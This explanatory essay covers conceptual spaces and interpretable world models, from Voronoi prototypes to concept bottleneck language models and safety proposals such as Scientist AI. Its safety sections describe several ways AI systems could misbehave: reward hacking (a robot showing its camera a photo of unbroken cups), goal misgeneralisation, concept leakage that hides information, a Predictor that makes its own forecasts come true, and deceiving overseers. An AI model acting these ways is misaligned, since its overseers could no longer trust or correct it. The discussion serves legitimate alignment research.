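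One way to get convex regions is to start from prototypes, the typical examples in Rosch's theory, and assign every point to the nearest one. The resulting partition of the space is called a Voronoi tessellation. The closer an item is to its prototype, the more typical it is.

Take two prototypes: a lime with a hue of 100 degrees on the colour circle and a diameter of 5 cm, and an orange with a hue of 30 degrees and a diameter of 8 cm. The distance between a fruit with hue $h$ and diameter $s$ and a prototype with hue $h_p$ and diameter $s_p$ is

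$$d = \sqrt{\left(w\,\frac{h - h_p}{10}\right)^2 + (s - s_p)^2}$$

The weight $w$ sets how much hue counts. If $w$ is 1, ten degrees of hue count as much as a centimetre.

| Fruit | Hue, diameter | To lime, to orange ($w=1$) | To lime, to orange ($w=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellowish lime | 80°, 5 cm | 2.0, 5.8 | 4.0, 10.4 |
| Mandarin | 30°, 5 cm | 7.0, 3.0 | 14.0, 3.0 |
| Unripe orange | 70°, 8 cm | 4.2, 4.0 | 6.7, 8.0 |

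With $w=1$, the unripe orange is just on the orange side of the boundary. The boundary is the straight line $0.7h - 3s = 26$, where every point is equally distant from both prototypes. A fruit 5 cm across counts as a lime once its hue passes 59 degrees, and one 8 cm across once its hue passes 71 degrees. Both regions are convex because the boundary is straight.

With $w=2$, the formula classifies the unripe orange as a lime. Adjustable weights are realistic, because people shift their attention between colour and size as the task changes, but they make the theory harder to test unless they are fixed in advance. Hue is a circle, with red at both 0 and 360 degrees, but the formula treats it as a line and so works only for part of it.

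### Chess strategies as regions

Some concepts, such as kinds of fruit, have obvious dimensions. A relation such as "bigger than" is harder to represent because it doesn't describe a single object. One solution is a space in which each point stands for a pair of objects and one axis is the difference in their sizes. "Bigger than" is then the half of the space where the difference is positive. Concepts such as justice are harder still because people don't agree on their dimensions.

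Banaee and Lowry (2025), in *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, tried to extend the theory to chess strategies, which are abstract and unfold over many moves. They described every position by seven numbers in three domains:

| Domain | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Force | material, mobility, space |
| Territory | control, flow |
| Conflict | pressure, vulnerability |

Mobility, for instance, is the number of legal moves a player has, and control is influence over the four central squares. Each game is represented as two paths through this space, one for White and one for Black, because the same position looks different from each side. Three strategies are represented as regions: attacking the king, sacrificing material for a better position, and dominating space on the board. The system recognises a strategy when a player's path stays inside that strategy's region for several moves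 and heads towards the region's centre.

Banaee and Lowry illustrate this with two annotated games between masters. In Tal against Hecht (1962), White's path stayed in the king-attack region for three moves after move 15, when expert commentators describe an assault. In Petrosian against Pachman (1961), White's path stayed in the sacrifice region for two moves after move 13, which also matches the commentary.

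Two games are enough to show that such a space can be built, but not that it recognises strategies reliably. The researchers do not report how often the space indicates an attack in games that have none, and they acknowledge that they would need a large collection of games to test it properly. They also set the regions' boundaries by hand. They describe a king attack as requiring low vulnerability in one passage and high vulnerability in another, which suggests how hard it is to draw these boundaries from intuition. People had done most of the conceptual work before the space was built, because "pressure" and "control" are already abstract chess concepts.

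### Extracting dimensions from a language model

Psychologists have usually built conceptual spaces from people's similarity judgements, which are expensive to collect. Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, looked for the dimensions of these spaces in a language model's vectors instead. An older approach takes a few sweet foods and a few that are not sweet, and uses the difference between the two groups' average vectors as the direction for sweetness. The result depends heavily on the examples, so if the only sweet food is a banana, the direction may represent yellowness instead.

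Kumar and colleagues replaced the examples with a description of a prototype. They gave Llama 3 8B a prompt asking for a one-word description of "food item banana" and took the internal vector at the last token. They also obtained a vector for the phrase "a very sweet food". The banana's position on the sweetness dimension is the dot product of the two:

$$\text{sweetness}(\text{banana}) = v_{\text{banana}} \cdot v_{\text{very sweet food}}$$

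At first this hardly worked. When the researchers compared pairs of foods on six taste dimensions, such as sweetness and bitterness, the model ranked the right food first only 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The vectors for general descriptions lay in a different part of the latent space from those for particular foods.

To bring them together, the researchers trained the model further on 123 properties. For each property, such as "long river", GPT-4o had supplied seven examples, including the Nile and the Amazon, and four descriptions that did not fit, such as "short river" and "small city". If $c$ is the average vector of the seven examples, $v_0$ is the vector of the right description and $v_1$ to $v_4$ are those of the wrong ones, training minimises

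$$-\log \frac{\exp(v_0 \cdot c / T)}{\sum_{k=0}^{4} \exp(v_k \cdot c / T)}$$

where $T$ is a constant that controls how strongly differences between the dot products count. The loss falls as the right description moves closer to its examples than the wrong ones are.

This small amount of training raised accuracy on taste from 53.5% to 72.4%. Adding comparisons of rocks, smells and music brought it to 72.6%, with no training on taste ratings. When asked to compare foods pair by pair, a version of the same model trained for the purpose scored 68.6%. Accuracy ranged from 79% for saltiness to 61% for bitterness, and larger models did no better on average. Across all 590 foods, predicted sweetness had a correlation of 0.75 with people's ratings. Most of the errors were on foods in the middle of the scale. For example, the model overestimated the sweetness of coffee with sugar and underestimated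 that of cola.

The method makes a latent space more readable by scoring each food on dimensions that people can name, but it does not recover a full conceptual space. The researchers took the dimensions from existing sets of ratings. They did not extract convex regions or test whether distances across the six taste dimensions predict which foods people find similar. The scores also come entirely from the language model's vectors, so they do not connect the model to actual food.

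### Training on human similarity judgements

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, reorganised the latent spaces of vision networks. These networks often represent small differences well, such as those between breeds of dog, but do less well with broad categories. People group lizards with other animals, but one network placed them near some plants and fruits because the photographs had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

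Human judgements are too scarce to train a large network directly, so the researchers used them to make a teacher. They started with a large existing vision model and learned a transformation of its vectors,

$$x' = Wx + b$$

that best reproduced people's choices in the odd-one-out task with photographs of objects. They trained the teacher to match how divided people were, as well as which object they rejected. A penalty discouraged $W$ from distorting the original space more than necessary. The finished teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of new triplets, close to the limit of about 67% set by disagreement among people.

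The researchers then applied the teacher to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and grouped its vectors into clusters. They drew triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher gave each pair a probability of being the most similar. Other vision networks, the students, learned to reproduce these probabilities. If the teacher gives pair $i$ probability $p_i$ and the student gives it $q_i$, the loss for one triplet is

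$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the pictures show a lizard, a dog and a fern. The teacher gives a probability of 0.7 to the pair lizard and dog, 0.2 to lizard and fern, and 0.1 to dog and fern. A student that relies on colour and background might give 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, for a loss of 0.59. If training changes these to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the loss falls to 0.02. A further penalty keeps the student's parameters near their original values, so that it doesn't lose the fine distinctions it has already learned.

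To test the student networks, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people at three levels of detail. Each figure below is the percentage of triplets on which a network agreed with the majority of people. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Kind of triplet | Networks before | Networks after | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
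| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary between categories | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest improvement was for broad categories, where the worst network had started barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The trained networks agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. A majority vote removes individual quirks, so this doesn't mean the networks represent human concepts better than people do. Training also brought the networks' uncertainty closer to people's. On broad categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

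Performance on ordinary tasks improved too. When a network had to learn each category from a single labelled picture, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy also rose when the test pictures came from different subtypes than the training pictures, and it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them.

Some of these gains might come from copying a strong teacher rather than from the human judgements. To test this for agreement with people, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared a student with a version that lacked the human alignment. When the two disagreed, every participant sided more often with the aligned student. Comparing classification scores before and after training cannot separate the two explanations. The method also partly builds in the reorganisation into broad categories, since every triplet contains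 two pictures from the same cluster.

Muttenthaler and colleagues list further limitations in their 2024 preprint of the same title. The networks do not adjust their similarities to context, human judgements contain errors, and people from different cultures may organise concepts differently. The researchers therefore doubt that perfect agreement with people is always desirable.

People differ in their concepts even within a group. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, collected short personal definitions from 125 people and used a sentence encoder to turn each definition into a single vector. A simple classifier used these vectors to predict what a person would count as an instance of a concept, with 63% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, and the highest achievable score is about 89% because people are not fully consistent in their own judgements. The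 definitions therefore contained some information about individual differences. A network trained on pooled judgements instead learns an average that may match nobody exactly.

Training on similarity judgements thus makes networks agree more with people and often perform better. It does little to make their vectors readable, because the entries still have no names. The networks already processed photographs before this training, and the human judgements give them no new contact with what the photographs show. On the selection theory of reference, such training mainly favours states that track what people consider similar.

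### Routing predictions through named concepts

A more direct way to make a network readable is to require it to base its predictions on named concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced such networks, called concept bottleneck models, in 2020. One might first estimate a bird's wing colour and beak shape from a photograph, then predict the species from those estimates alone. If the network gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct it and get a new prediction.

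Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, released in 2026. Steerling learns by filling in hidden tokens, a block at a time, instead of always predicting the next one. To build its list of concepts, the company had another language model tag 44 million passages of text, then grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, such as English football or vehicle failures. A separate program used this list to label the passages in the training text. The concepts therefore have names people can understand, but they come from a language model's descriptions of text.

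Just before Steerling scores the possible tokens, a concept module divides its internal vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{named concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unnamed concepts}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}$$

Here $K_i$ is the vector for named concept $i$, and $k_i$, between 0 and 1, is how active the concept is. The unnamed concepts are directions that the network learns for itself, and there are three times as many of them as named concepts. The residual is whatever remains. Each token's score is the dot product of $h$ with that token's vector $W_y$, so the score divides exactly into the contributions of individual concepts. For a reply about putting all one's savings into one stock, for example, the concepts labelled "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets" contributed most.

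The parts add up to $h$ exactly because the residual is defined as whatever is left over, so this would hold for any choice of concepts, even a useless one. The division is informative only if the named concepts account for much of $h$. To encourage this, Guide Labs rewards correct concept labels during training, sometimes removes part of the residual, and trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss.

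Guide Labs reports that named and unnamed concepts together account for 0.876 of the total contribution to Steerling's token scores. In a hypothetical example, named concepts contribute 0.8 to the score of the token "breaks", unnamed concepts 2.4 and the residual 0.4. On the company's measure, concepts account for $3.2/3.6$, or 0.89, of the total, but named concepts alone account for only 0.22. The published figure could therefore be high even if most of the prediction came from parts of the model that people cannot interpret.

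Organising the latent space around human concepts appears to reduce performance moderately. Guide Labs reports that Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the averages for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In the company's smaller experiments, measures of interpretability improved as the models grew. These results all come from the developer, and another language model judged how well the concepts' vectors matched their names.

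If the named concepts work as intended, adding a concept's vector should make the model write about that concept. Guide Labs tested this with 72 concepts late in the main stage of training, again using a language model as judge. The judge gave two scores, each from 0 to 2.

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming and describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
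| Adding the concept's vector | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Adding the vector made the concept slightly stronger in the text than asking for it did, but the text was much worse. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. Guide Labs attributes this to the lack of such changes in the model's training, and added a steering phase to the next stage.

The concept module mainly makes Steerling more readable and provides a way to control it. It also builds in agreement with a list of human-readable labels, which is weaker than agreement with how people relate concepts to one another. Steerling has the same contact with the world as other models trained on text.

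### Concept leakage

A named concept can be misleading even when its stated contribution to the output is exact. Concept leakage occurs when the part of the network labelled with a concept also encodes information the label does not cover. Guide Labs gives the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. A concept's activity can be any value between 0 and 1, so the network might set "sports" to 0.8 in reports on men's matches and 0.9 in reports on women's, and use the difference to choose pronouns. Someone checking the list of contributing concepts would see "sports" but would not see that gender had affected the output.

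Leakage arises because training rewards good predictions as well as accurate labels. If extra information improves the prediction, training pushes the network to encode it wherever it can. Koh and colleagues guarded against this by training the concept detector separately and giving the rest of the network the correct labels. Steerling uses a partial version of this safeguard. At the start of training, the correct labels always replace its own estimates of the named concepts, but by the end only half the time, because the finished model has to work without them.

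Guide Labs also penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts of the vector. This makes the two parts less likely to duplicate each other, but it wouldn't detect gender information encoded in the "sports" concept, because that leakage is within the named part. None of the company's four measures of interpretability tests for this directly. A better test would be to train a probe on passages with identical concept labels to predict the writer's or subject's gender from the activity of the named concepts. If the probe succeeded, and shifting the activity along the probe's direction changed the pronouns, the model would be using information missing from the labels.

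Dimensions extracted from language models have a similar problem. A direction named "sweetness" may also track yellowness.

### Sentences as concepts

In December 2024, researchers at Meta published the Large Concept Model, which predicts whole sentences instead of tokens. An existing encoder called SONAR turns each sentence of a text into a vector. The model predicts the next vector from the earlier ones, and a decoder turns the prediction into words. Because SONAR gives similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning across many languages, the model can process a text in one language and answer in another.

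Like V-JEPA 2's predictor, a network that outputs a single sentence vector can't represent several possible continuations, and a vector that falls between them may not decode into a sensible sentence. Meta's researchers got better results from versions that start with random noise and gradually turn it into one plausible vector. They reported that the largest version, with 7 billion parameters, summarised texts in many languages better than ordinary language models of the same size.

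Later designs have moved back towards tokens. SONAR-LLM, from 2025, still predicts sentence vectors, but it is trained on how well those vectors decode into the right tokens. Dynamic Large Concept Models let the network learn where to divide a text, so the units need not be sentences.

The name "concept" is misleading because the units of Meta's model are sentence embeddings. "The cup is fragile" combines at least two concepts, and its vector has no separate part for either. Sentence embeddings do contain information about concepts. In their study of personal definitions, Durstewitz and Buehler could identify the concept a person had defined even after removing the word itself. But containing this information does not make a vector a representation organised into concepts, with recognisable dimensions or regions.

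Predicting sentences may improve performance on long or multilingual texts, and people can read each step by decoding it. But decoding a step doesn't explain why the model chose it, while named concepts can partly explain a model's choices. Sentence vectors also give the model no more contact with real objects, such as cups, because SONAR learned its vectors from language.

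## Human-readable world models as a safety proposal

Steerling's named concepts show people part of what drives a prediction. Some safety researchers also want a world model whose parts correspond to human concepts, so that people can write goals and limits in terms of those parts. Developers usually set a system's goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour they like, and the system can learn a different goal from the one they meant. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the end.

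If the robot that handles cups had a readable world model, its developers could write a limit as code:

```python
def broken_cups(state):
    return sum(cup.condition == "broken" for cup in state.cups)
```

A planner could run the transition model on each possible action and reject any that raised the expected number of broken cups too much. A robot rewarded for what its camera records could earn the same reward by holding a photograph of whole cups in front of the lens, but an accurate model would still count the broken ones. An overseer could also read the variable to see how many broken cups the robot expects. In an ordinary network, nobody knows which of the thousands of vector entries to use for these checks.

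Researchers have built readable models of board games and simple video games. The safety proposals, which are still mostly theoretical, need a model that also covers people, laboratories and computer networks.

### Scientist AI

In June 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, the system would make predictions about the world but would not be able to act independently. Bengio and his colleagues had described the design earlier that year in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. A world model would generate theories that explain the available observations, expressed as statements of cause and effect in ordinary or formal language. A neural network, called the inference machine, would use these theories to give probabilistic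 answers to questions.

The system would keep many theories at once and weight each one by how well it explains the data and how short it is:

$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory}) \times 2^{-\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ is the theory's length in bits. Suppose that under one theory a certain glaze withstands boiling water, and under another, three bits longer, it does so only on a warm cup. If both explain past observations equally well, the shorter theory gets a weight of 8/9 and the longer one 1/9. The chance that boiling water will crack a cold cup is 0.01 under the first theory and 0.9 under the second. A system that used only the more likely theory would report a risk of 1%. The weighted average is 11%, because it includes a danger that only the less likely theory predicts.

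Only the theories would be easy to read. The rules of Go fit on one page, but a program needs a large network to play well, and the designers expect other domains to need the same combination of a short theory and a large network. Many of the inference machine's answers would therefore come from a network that people cannot interpret, although a user could keep asking for more detailed explanations of any step.

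Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, build the design around a network called the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output is 0.05. A language model estimates the probability of the next token instead, and because people often write things that are false, the text it rates as likely can be false too.

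A program would separate direct observations from things people have said. If a website claims that a glaze is safe for food, the training data would record only that the website made the claim on a certain date. Whether the glaze is safe would be a hidden variable, which the Predictor would have to estimate because it helps explain why this site and others wrote what they did. A second component, the Explainer, would propose more hidden variables of this kind.

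Training must also never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. LawZero compares the danger to a footballer predicting that his team will lose and then playing badly to make the prediction come true. A Predictor trained on a fixed set of past data earns no reward for influencing events. It can still forecast the effects of its own answers, and a surrounding program would use these forecasts as a guardrail. For example, if a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, the program withholds the answer if the forecasts show that releasing it would raise the probability of harm too much.

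Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would carry too high a risk of a specified harm even behind the guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and $C$ is the most by which training could multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The theorem does not supply either number. $R$ may be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and $C$ may be small because nothing in training rewards those errors. Both arguments are plausible, but neither replaces an estimate from a trained system. The bound also leaves out harm from honest mistakes and deliberate misuse.

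The program that separates observations from claims exists so far only as a list of requirements. In July 2026 LawZero announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). The 2025 plan also includes a quicker version, in which developers would fine-tune an existing language model to act as a guardrail for other systems. Bengio now believes developers could turn the Predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026. Wiblin also reports that critics doubt the design would be so sound in practice, or that it will arrive in time to matter.

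### Proofs about an explicit model

The guardrail estimates whether an action is safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed the stronger requirement that an AI system come with a proof of safety. Their framework has an explicit world model, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that uses the model to check whether the system's behaviour meets the specification. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach.

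Suppose that, in the model, a dropped cup breaks with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and the robot drops at most 1 cup in 100 when it hands them over slowly but up to 30 in 100 when it tosses them. The specification allows a breakage risk of at most 1%. For the slow hand-over, the verifier can prove that the risk is at most $0.01 \times 0.9$, or 0.9%, so it approves the action. For the toss, the risk could be as high as 27%, so the verifier cannot prove that the action meets the specification.

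The proof is about the model, so if the model omits a loose rug and the robot slips on it, the proof is still valid but the cup breaks. People therefore have to be able to read the model and look for omissions, which is harder than checking a proof. The programs that predicted random board-game moves accurately and then lost to good players had a similar weakness.

The specification is also hard to write. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that nobody can list every unacceptable outcome in advance, and recommends blocking an action if it is too likely to violate any plausible interpretation of the specification. This is more cautious than relying on a single interpretation, but someone must still decide which interpretations are plausible and how much risk to accept. Aviation regulators can require less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours because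 engineers know how to estimate that rate. According to the paper, researchers are still far from being able to make such estimates for AI.

### A world model without an agent

In *Research Agenda* (2025), Thane Ruthenis proposes building a powerful world model with no agent attached. A process would compress very large and varied data into a symbolic program. Researchers would then study the program for knowledge that could make advanced AI safe, such as a complete method for interpreting neural networks. Ruthenis compares the work to understanding a huge codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

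The case for this rests on minimum description length, since the shortest program states a shared fact once and refers back to it. Ruthenis would measure length in a language that people already understand, such as Python. The process might shorten the program by inventing its own language, but the definitions of that language would count towards the total length. The shortest definitions should then build on Python in small steps that a reader can follow. A neural network would make a long definition because the program would have to list every parameter.

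A list of parameters is a poor choice only if something shorter does the same job. Ruthenis believes something shorter exists, partly because people understand complicated things by dividing them into parts, as when a biologist explains a body by its organs and an organ by its cells. But people also recognise faces without being able to say how, and Ruthenis accepts that people may grasp some parts of their world models only by intuition. Ruthenis also argues that requiring Python adds a fixed overhead, since any general-purpose language can run an interpreter for any other. This is true of the program's length, but we can infer little from it about how long the process would take to find the program.

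Ruthenis divides the work into three problems:

| Problem | Example | Ruthenis's assessment in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn an abstraction from its parts | find the cell, given its molecules | well-developed theory |
| Recognise it in new data | see that a moving pattern is one object | clear idea, no formal definition |
| Sort data into suitable sets | collect many examples of the same thing | preliminary ideas only |

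The problems depend on one another. A system needs many examples of cups to learn what a cup is, but it cannot collect them until it can recognise a cup. AXIOM avoids this circularity because its designers built in the assumption that scenes consist of objects. Ruthenis wants a process that also works for cells, economies and laws of physics, and optimistically expects the research to take three to five years.

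### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Ruthenis's agenda depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth has been trying to make precise. It holds that the world itself favours certain concepts, so that very different minds will arrive at them. In Ruthenis's version, the low-level parts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a system are independent of one another once its high-level state $\Lambda$ is known:

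$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \Lambda)$$

For example, a sealed crate contains either all porcelain cups or all plastic ones, with equal probability. During transport, each porcelain cup chips with a probability of 0.3 and each plastic one with a probability of 0.01. Before anyone opens the crate, the chance that a given cup has chipped is 0.155. If the first cup taken out is chipped, the chance that the next one is chipped rises to 0.29, because the crate is now probably porcelain. But someone who already knew that the cups were porcelain would put the chance at 0.3 whether or not the first was chipped. The material accounts for all the information that one cup provides about another, and a person could infer it from any handful of cups. On this hypothesis, "porcelain" is a good concept because of facts about the crates themselves, so it would also be useful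 to a machine that had never met a person.

Language and vision models partially converge, which supports the hypothesis, but this convergence may reflect the habits of the people who wrote the text and took the photographs. Data from instruments such as weather stations would allow a cleaner test.

Other results count against the hypothesis. The convergence is incomplete, and the network trained on simulated orbits did not learn the law of gravity, which is one of the best candidates for a natural abstraction in physics. A defender can reply that the hypothesis is about systems that learn efficiently and generalise widely, and that this network did neither. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender could say that any system lacking a human concept is not yet capable enough.

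### Modular induction

Modular induction is an attempt to specify an algorithm that would learn a world model made of recognisable concepts. It also relies on compression, and its failures show why a short description is not necessarily readable.

The simplest version works on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. Some patterns, such as a six-cell shape called a beehive, stay the same from one step to the next. If a grid contains 100 beehives, a file could list all 600 live cells, or it could describe a beehive once and list 100 positions. An algorithm that searches for the smallest file would therefore tend to discover beehives. It could also build a hierarchy of concepts by describing larger patterns in terms of smaller ones.

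This works only for exact copies, and no two oak trees have their atoms in the same arrangement. A second version measures likeness by $K(x \mid y)$, the length of the shortest program that turns $y$ into $x$. Each concept has a prototype $P$ and instances $I_i$, and costs

$$K(P) + \sum_i \left( K(I_i \mid P) + c_i \right)$$

where $K(P)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the prototype, and $c_i$ covers details such as an instance's position. The hope is that the cheapest set of concepts will include "oak tree". In fact the cheapest solution is likely to be a single concept with the whole world as its prototype and its only instance. One large program can share code among all its parts, so dividing it into concepts only makes the total longer.

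A third version replaces each prototype with a short function that generates instances. With no input, a function for oak leaves would produce an average leaf, and longer inputs would produce stranger ones. Limiting the length of each function stops any one of them from describing the whole world, but functions can call simpler ones, so complicated concepts remain possible. This version also has a loophole, because inputs have no length limit. The algorithm could build an interpreter for a programming language, which can be fairly short or split across several functions, and then give it a program for the whole world as input.

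Nobody has closed this loophole without creating other problems. All three versions also describe a world at a single moment, with no transition model, and would search by brute force, so they are thought experiments rather than software.

### Drift to unfamiliar concepts

Even if a system starts with human concepts, pressure to predict well may lead it to others. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives several reasons to expect this from artificial general intelligence. There are many ways to divide up the world, and people's needs and senses influenced the ones they use. Other concepts may be more useful for a given task. And if the deepest facts about the world are very unlike everyday ideas, a system that models the world better will move further from those ideas. Similarly, a physicist who appeared in the year 500 with a box of electronics would have trouble explaining how it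 worked.

According to the essay, some concepts are likely to be more stable than others. Once a system can reliably pick out dogs, there may be no better way to do so than by the features people use. Concepts in physics and mathematics are more likely to change, as they have throughout history. A system would also invent concepts for special purposes, as people invented the pawn when they invented chess. These last two kinds are a particular problem for safety, because overseers would most want to follow a system's reasoning when it proposes new science.

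*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* offers a partial reply. Quantum physics is more accurate than chemistry, but using it to predict the behaviour of a large molecule takes far too much computation. A system with limited resources would therefore tend to use chemical concepts for chemical questions and biological concepts for living things, much as people do. This reply is weaker for more powerful systems, because one with a thousand times the computing power could do without some of the approximations that people need. The essay notes that computational demands matter less for more advanced systems.

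Ruthenis answers that an unfamiliar concept can be explained if its definition leads back to familiar ones in small steps. GPT-6 Astra's written notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games are a modest precedent, but small games don't test how long such a chain of definitions can get before it takes too long to read.

A change of concepts could also break a limit that used to work. The function that counts broken cups works only if the model contains cups. If the system later replaces cups with a finer description of ceramic fragments and their bonds, the list of cups may be empty, and the function would then return zero however many cups had broken.

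### Variables that lose their meaning

An optimiser, meaning any process that searches for the model with the best score, may not use a variable as its designers intended. Suppose researchers fix the transition model by writing an accurate simulation of chemistry, and let the optimiser choose only the starting positions of the atoms and a rule for turning the simulated state into predicted observations. They hope the simulated world will contain diamonds wherever the real one does. But a detailed simulation of chemistry can contain a working computer. The optimiser might arrange the atoms into a computer that runs a better prediction method, and choose a rule that reads the predictions off its simulated screen. The predictions would be excellent, but the simulated atoms would not correspond to anything in the real world.

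Concept leakage in Steerling is a milder case of the same problem. In Scientist AI, the variable for "this glaze is safe" could come to track whether people would call the glaze safe. The two differ only when people are wrong, which is when an independent prediction would be most valuable. Training on judges' preferences had the same problem in the argument about reference.

Bengio and colleagues expect the model to settle on the factual reading because one fact can explain many reports at once, though they say this assumption needs testing. They also require the probabilities in an explanation to be consistent, so that a misleading chain of reasoning raises the training loss. But statements can be consistent even if "safe" means "said to be safe" throughout, so direct measurements are needed to establish the meaning, because they show cases where the common opinion was mistaken. The design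 should therefore work best in subjects with many measurements, such as drug trials, and worst where nearly all the evidence is what people say, such as whether a conversation has manipulated someone. The researchers also accept that parts of the network could hold information that never appears in its statements.

Designers can sometimes make it impossible for a model to misuse a structure. A convolutional network, a common design for processing images, applies the same operations at every position in a picture, so its convolutional layers cannot learn a separate rule for cups in the top left corner. Nobody knows how to write an equally strict constraint for a concept like "harm". Another suggestion is to look for information shared by many different models of the same data. A strawberry in a kitchen should appear in some form in every good model of that kitchen, whereas a computer hidden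 among one model's simulated atoms would be peculiar to that model.

### Readability and performance

A readable model may also perform worse, as Steerling's benchmark scores suggest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* claims that a readable system could predict at least as well as a single large network, because separate causes can recombine in new situations. Where no simple theory explains a relationship, the world model could specify a small neural network for that relationship alone. The paper offers no experiment to support this argument. It also acknowledges that researchers have tried its methods for generating theories only on short theories in particular fields.

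Symbolic systems have a long record of disappointing results, which counts against all these proposals. Ruthenis replies that those systems failed because they searched for the right answer by moving from one symbolic structure to another, which is very inefficient. A neural network could do the searching as long as the result is symbolic. Language models that write world models as code already work this way. However, PPO eventually overtook PoE-World at Pong, and no comparable program covers anything as varied as a hospital.

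Under competition, even a modest loss of performance matters. A company could use a readable system that is 10% worse as a check on a more capable one, but according to the 2025 paper, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards.

### Concepts without goals

A system can understand what people value without valuing it. Con artists, for example, need to understand other people's hopes and fears very well. LawZero acknowledges that its Predictor could judge whether an action violates a moral principle without caring about the principle. It considers this an advantage, because a system with no preferences has no reason to deceive anyone.

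That leaves the choice of goals to whoever uses the system. A user could turn the Predictor into an agent with the user's goals by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some aim and carrying out each answer. The guardrail is meant to prevent dangerous cases, but it covers only the harms its designers have specified. A specification can also be flawed even when its concepts are clear. "Reduce the number of people with deadly diseases" uses only familiar ideas, but a planner could achieve it by killing everyone.

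Human concepts also make some kinds of harm easier. To obey a rule against manipulating people, a system needs concepts of belief, trust and persuasion, which it would also need in order to manipulate them. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the possibility of restricting a system to fundamental physics to make human psychology harder for it to model. Such a system would be worse at deceiving its overseers, but it would also be unable to apply a rule about deception.
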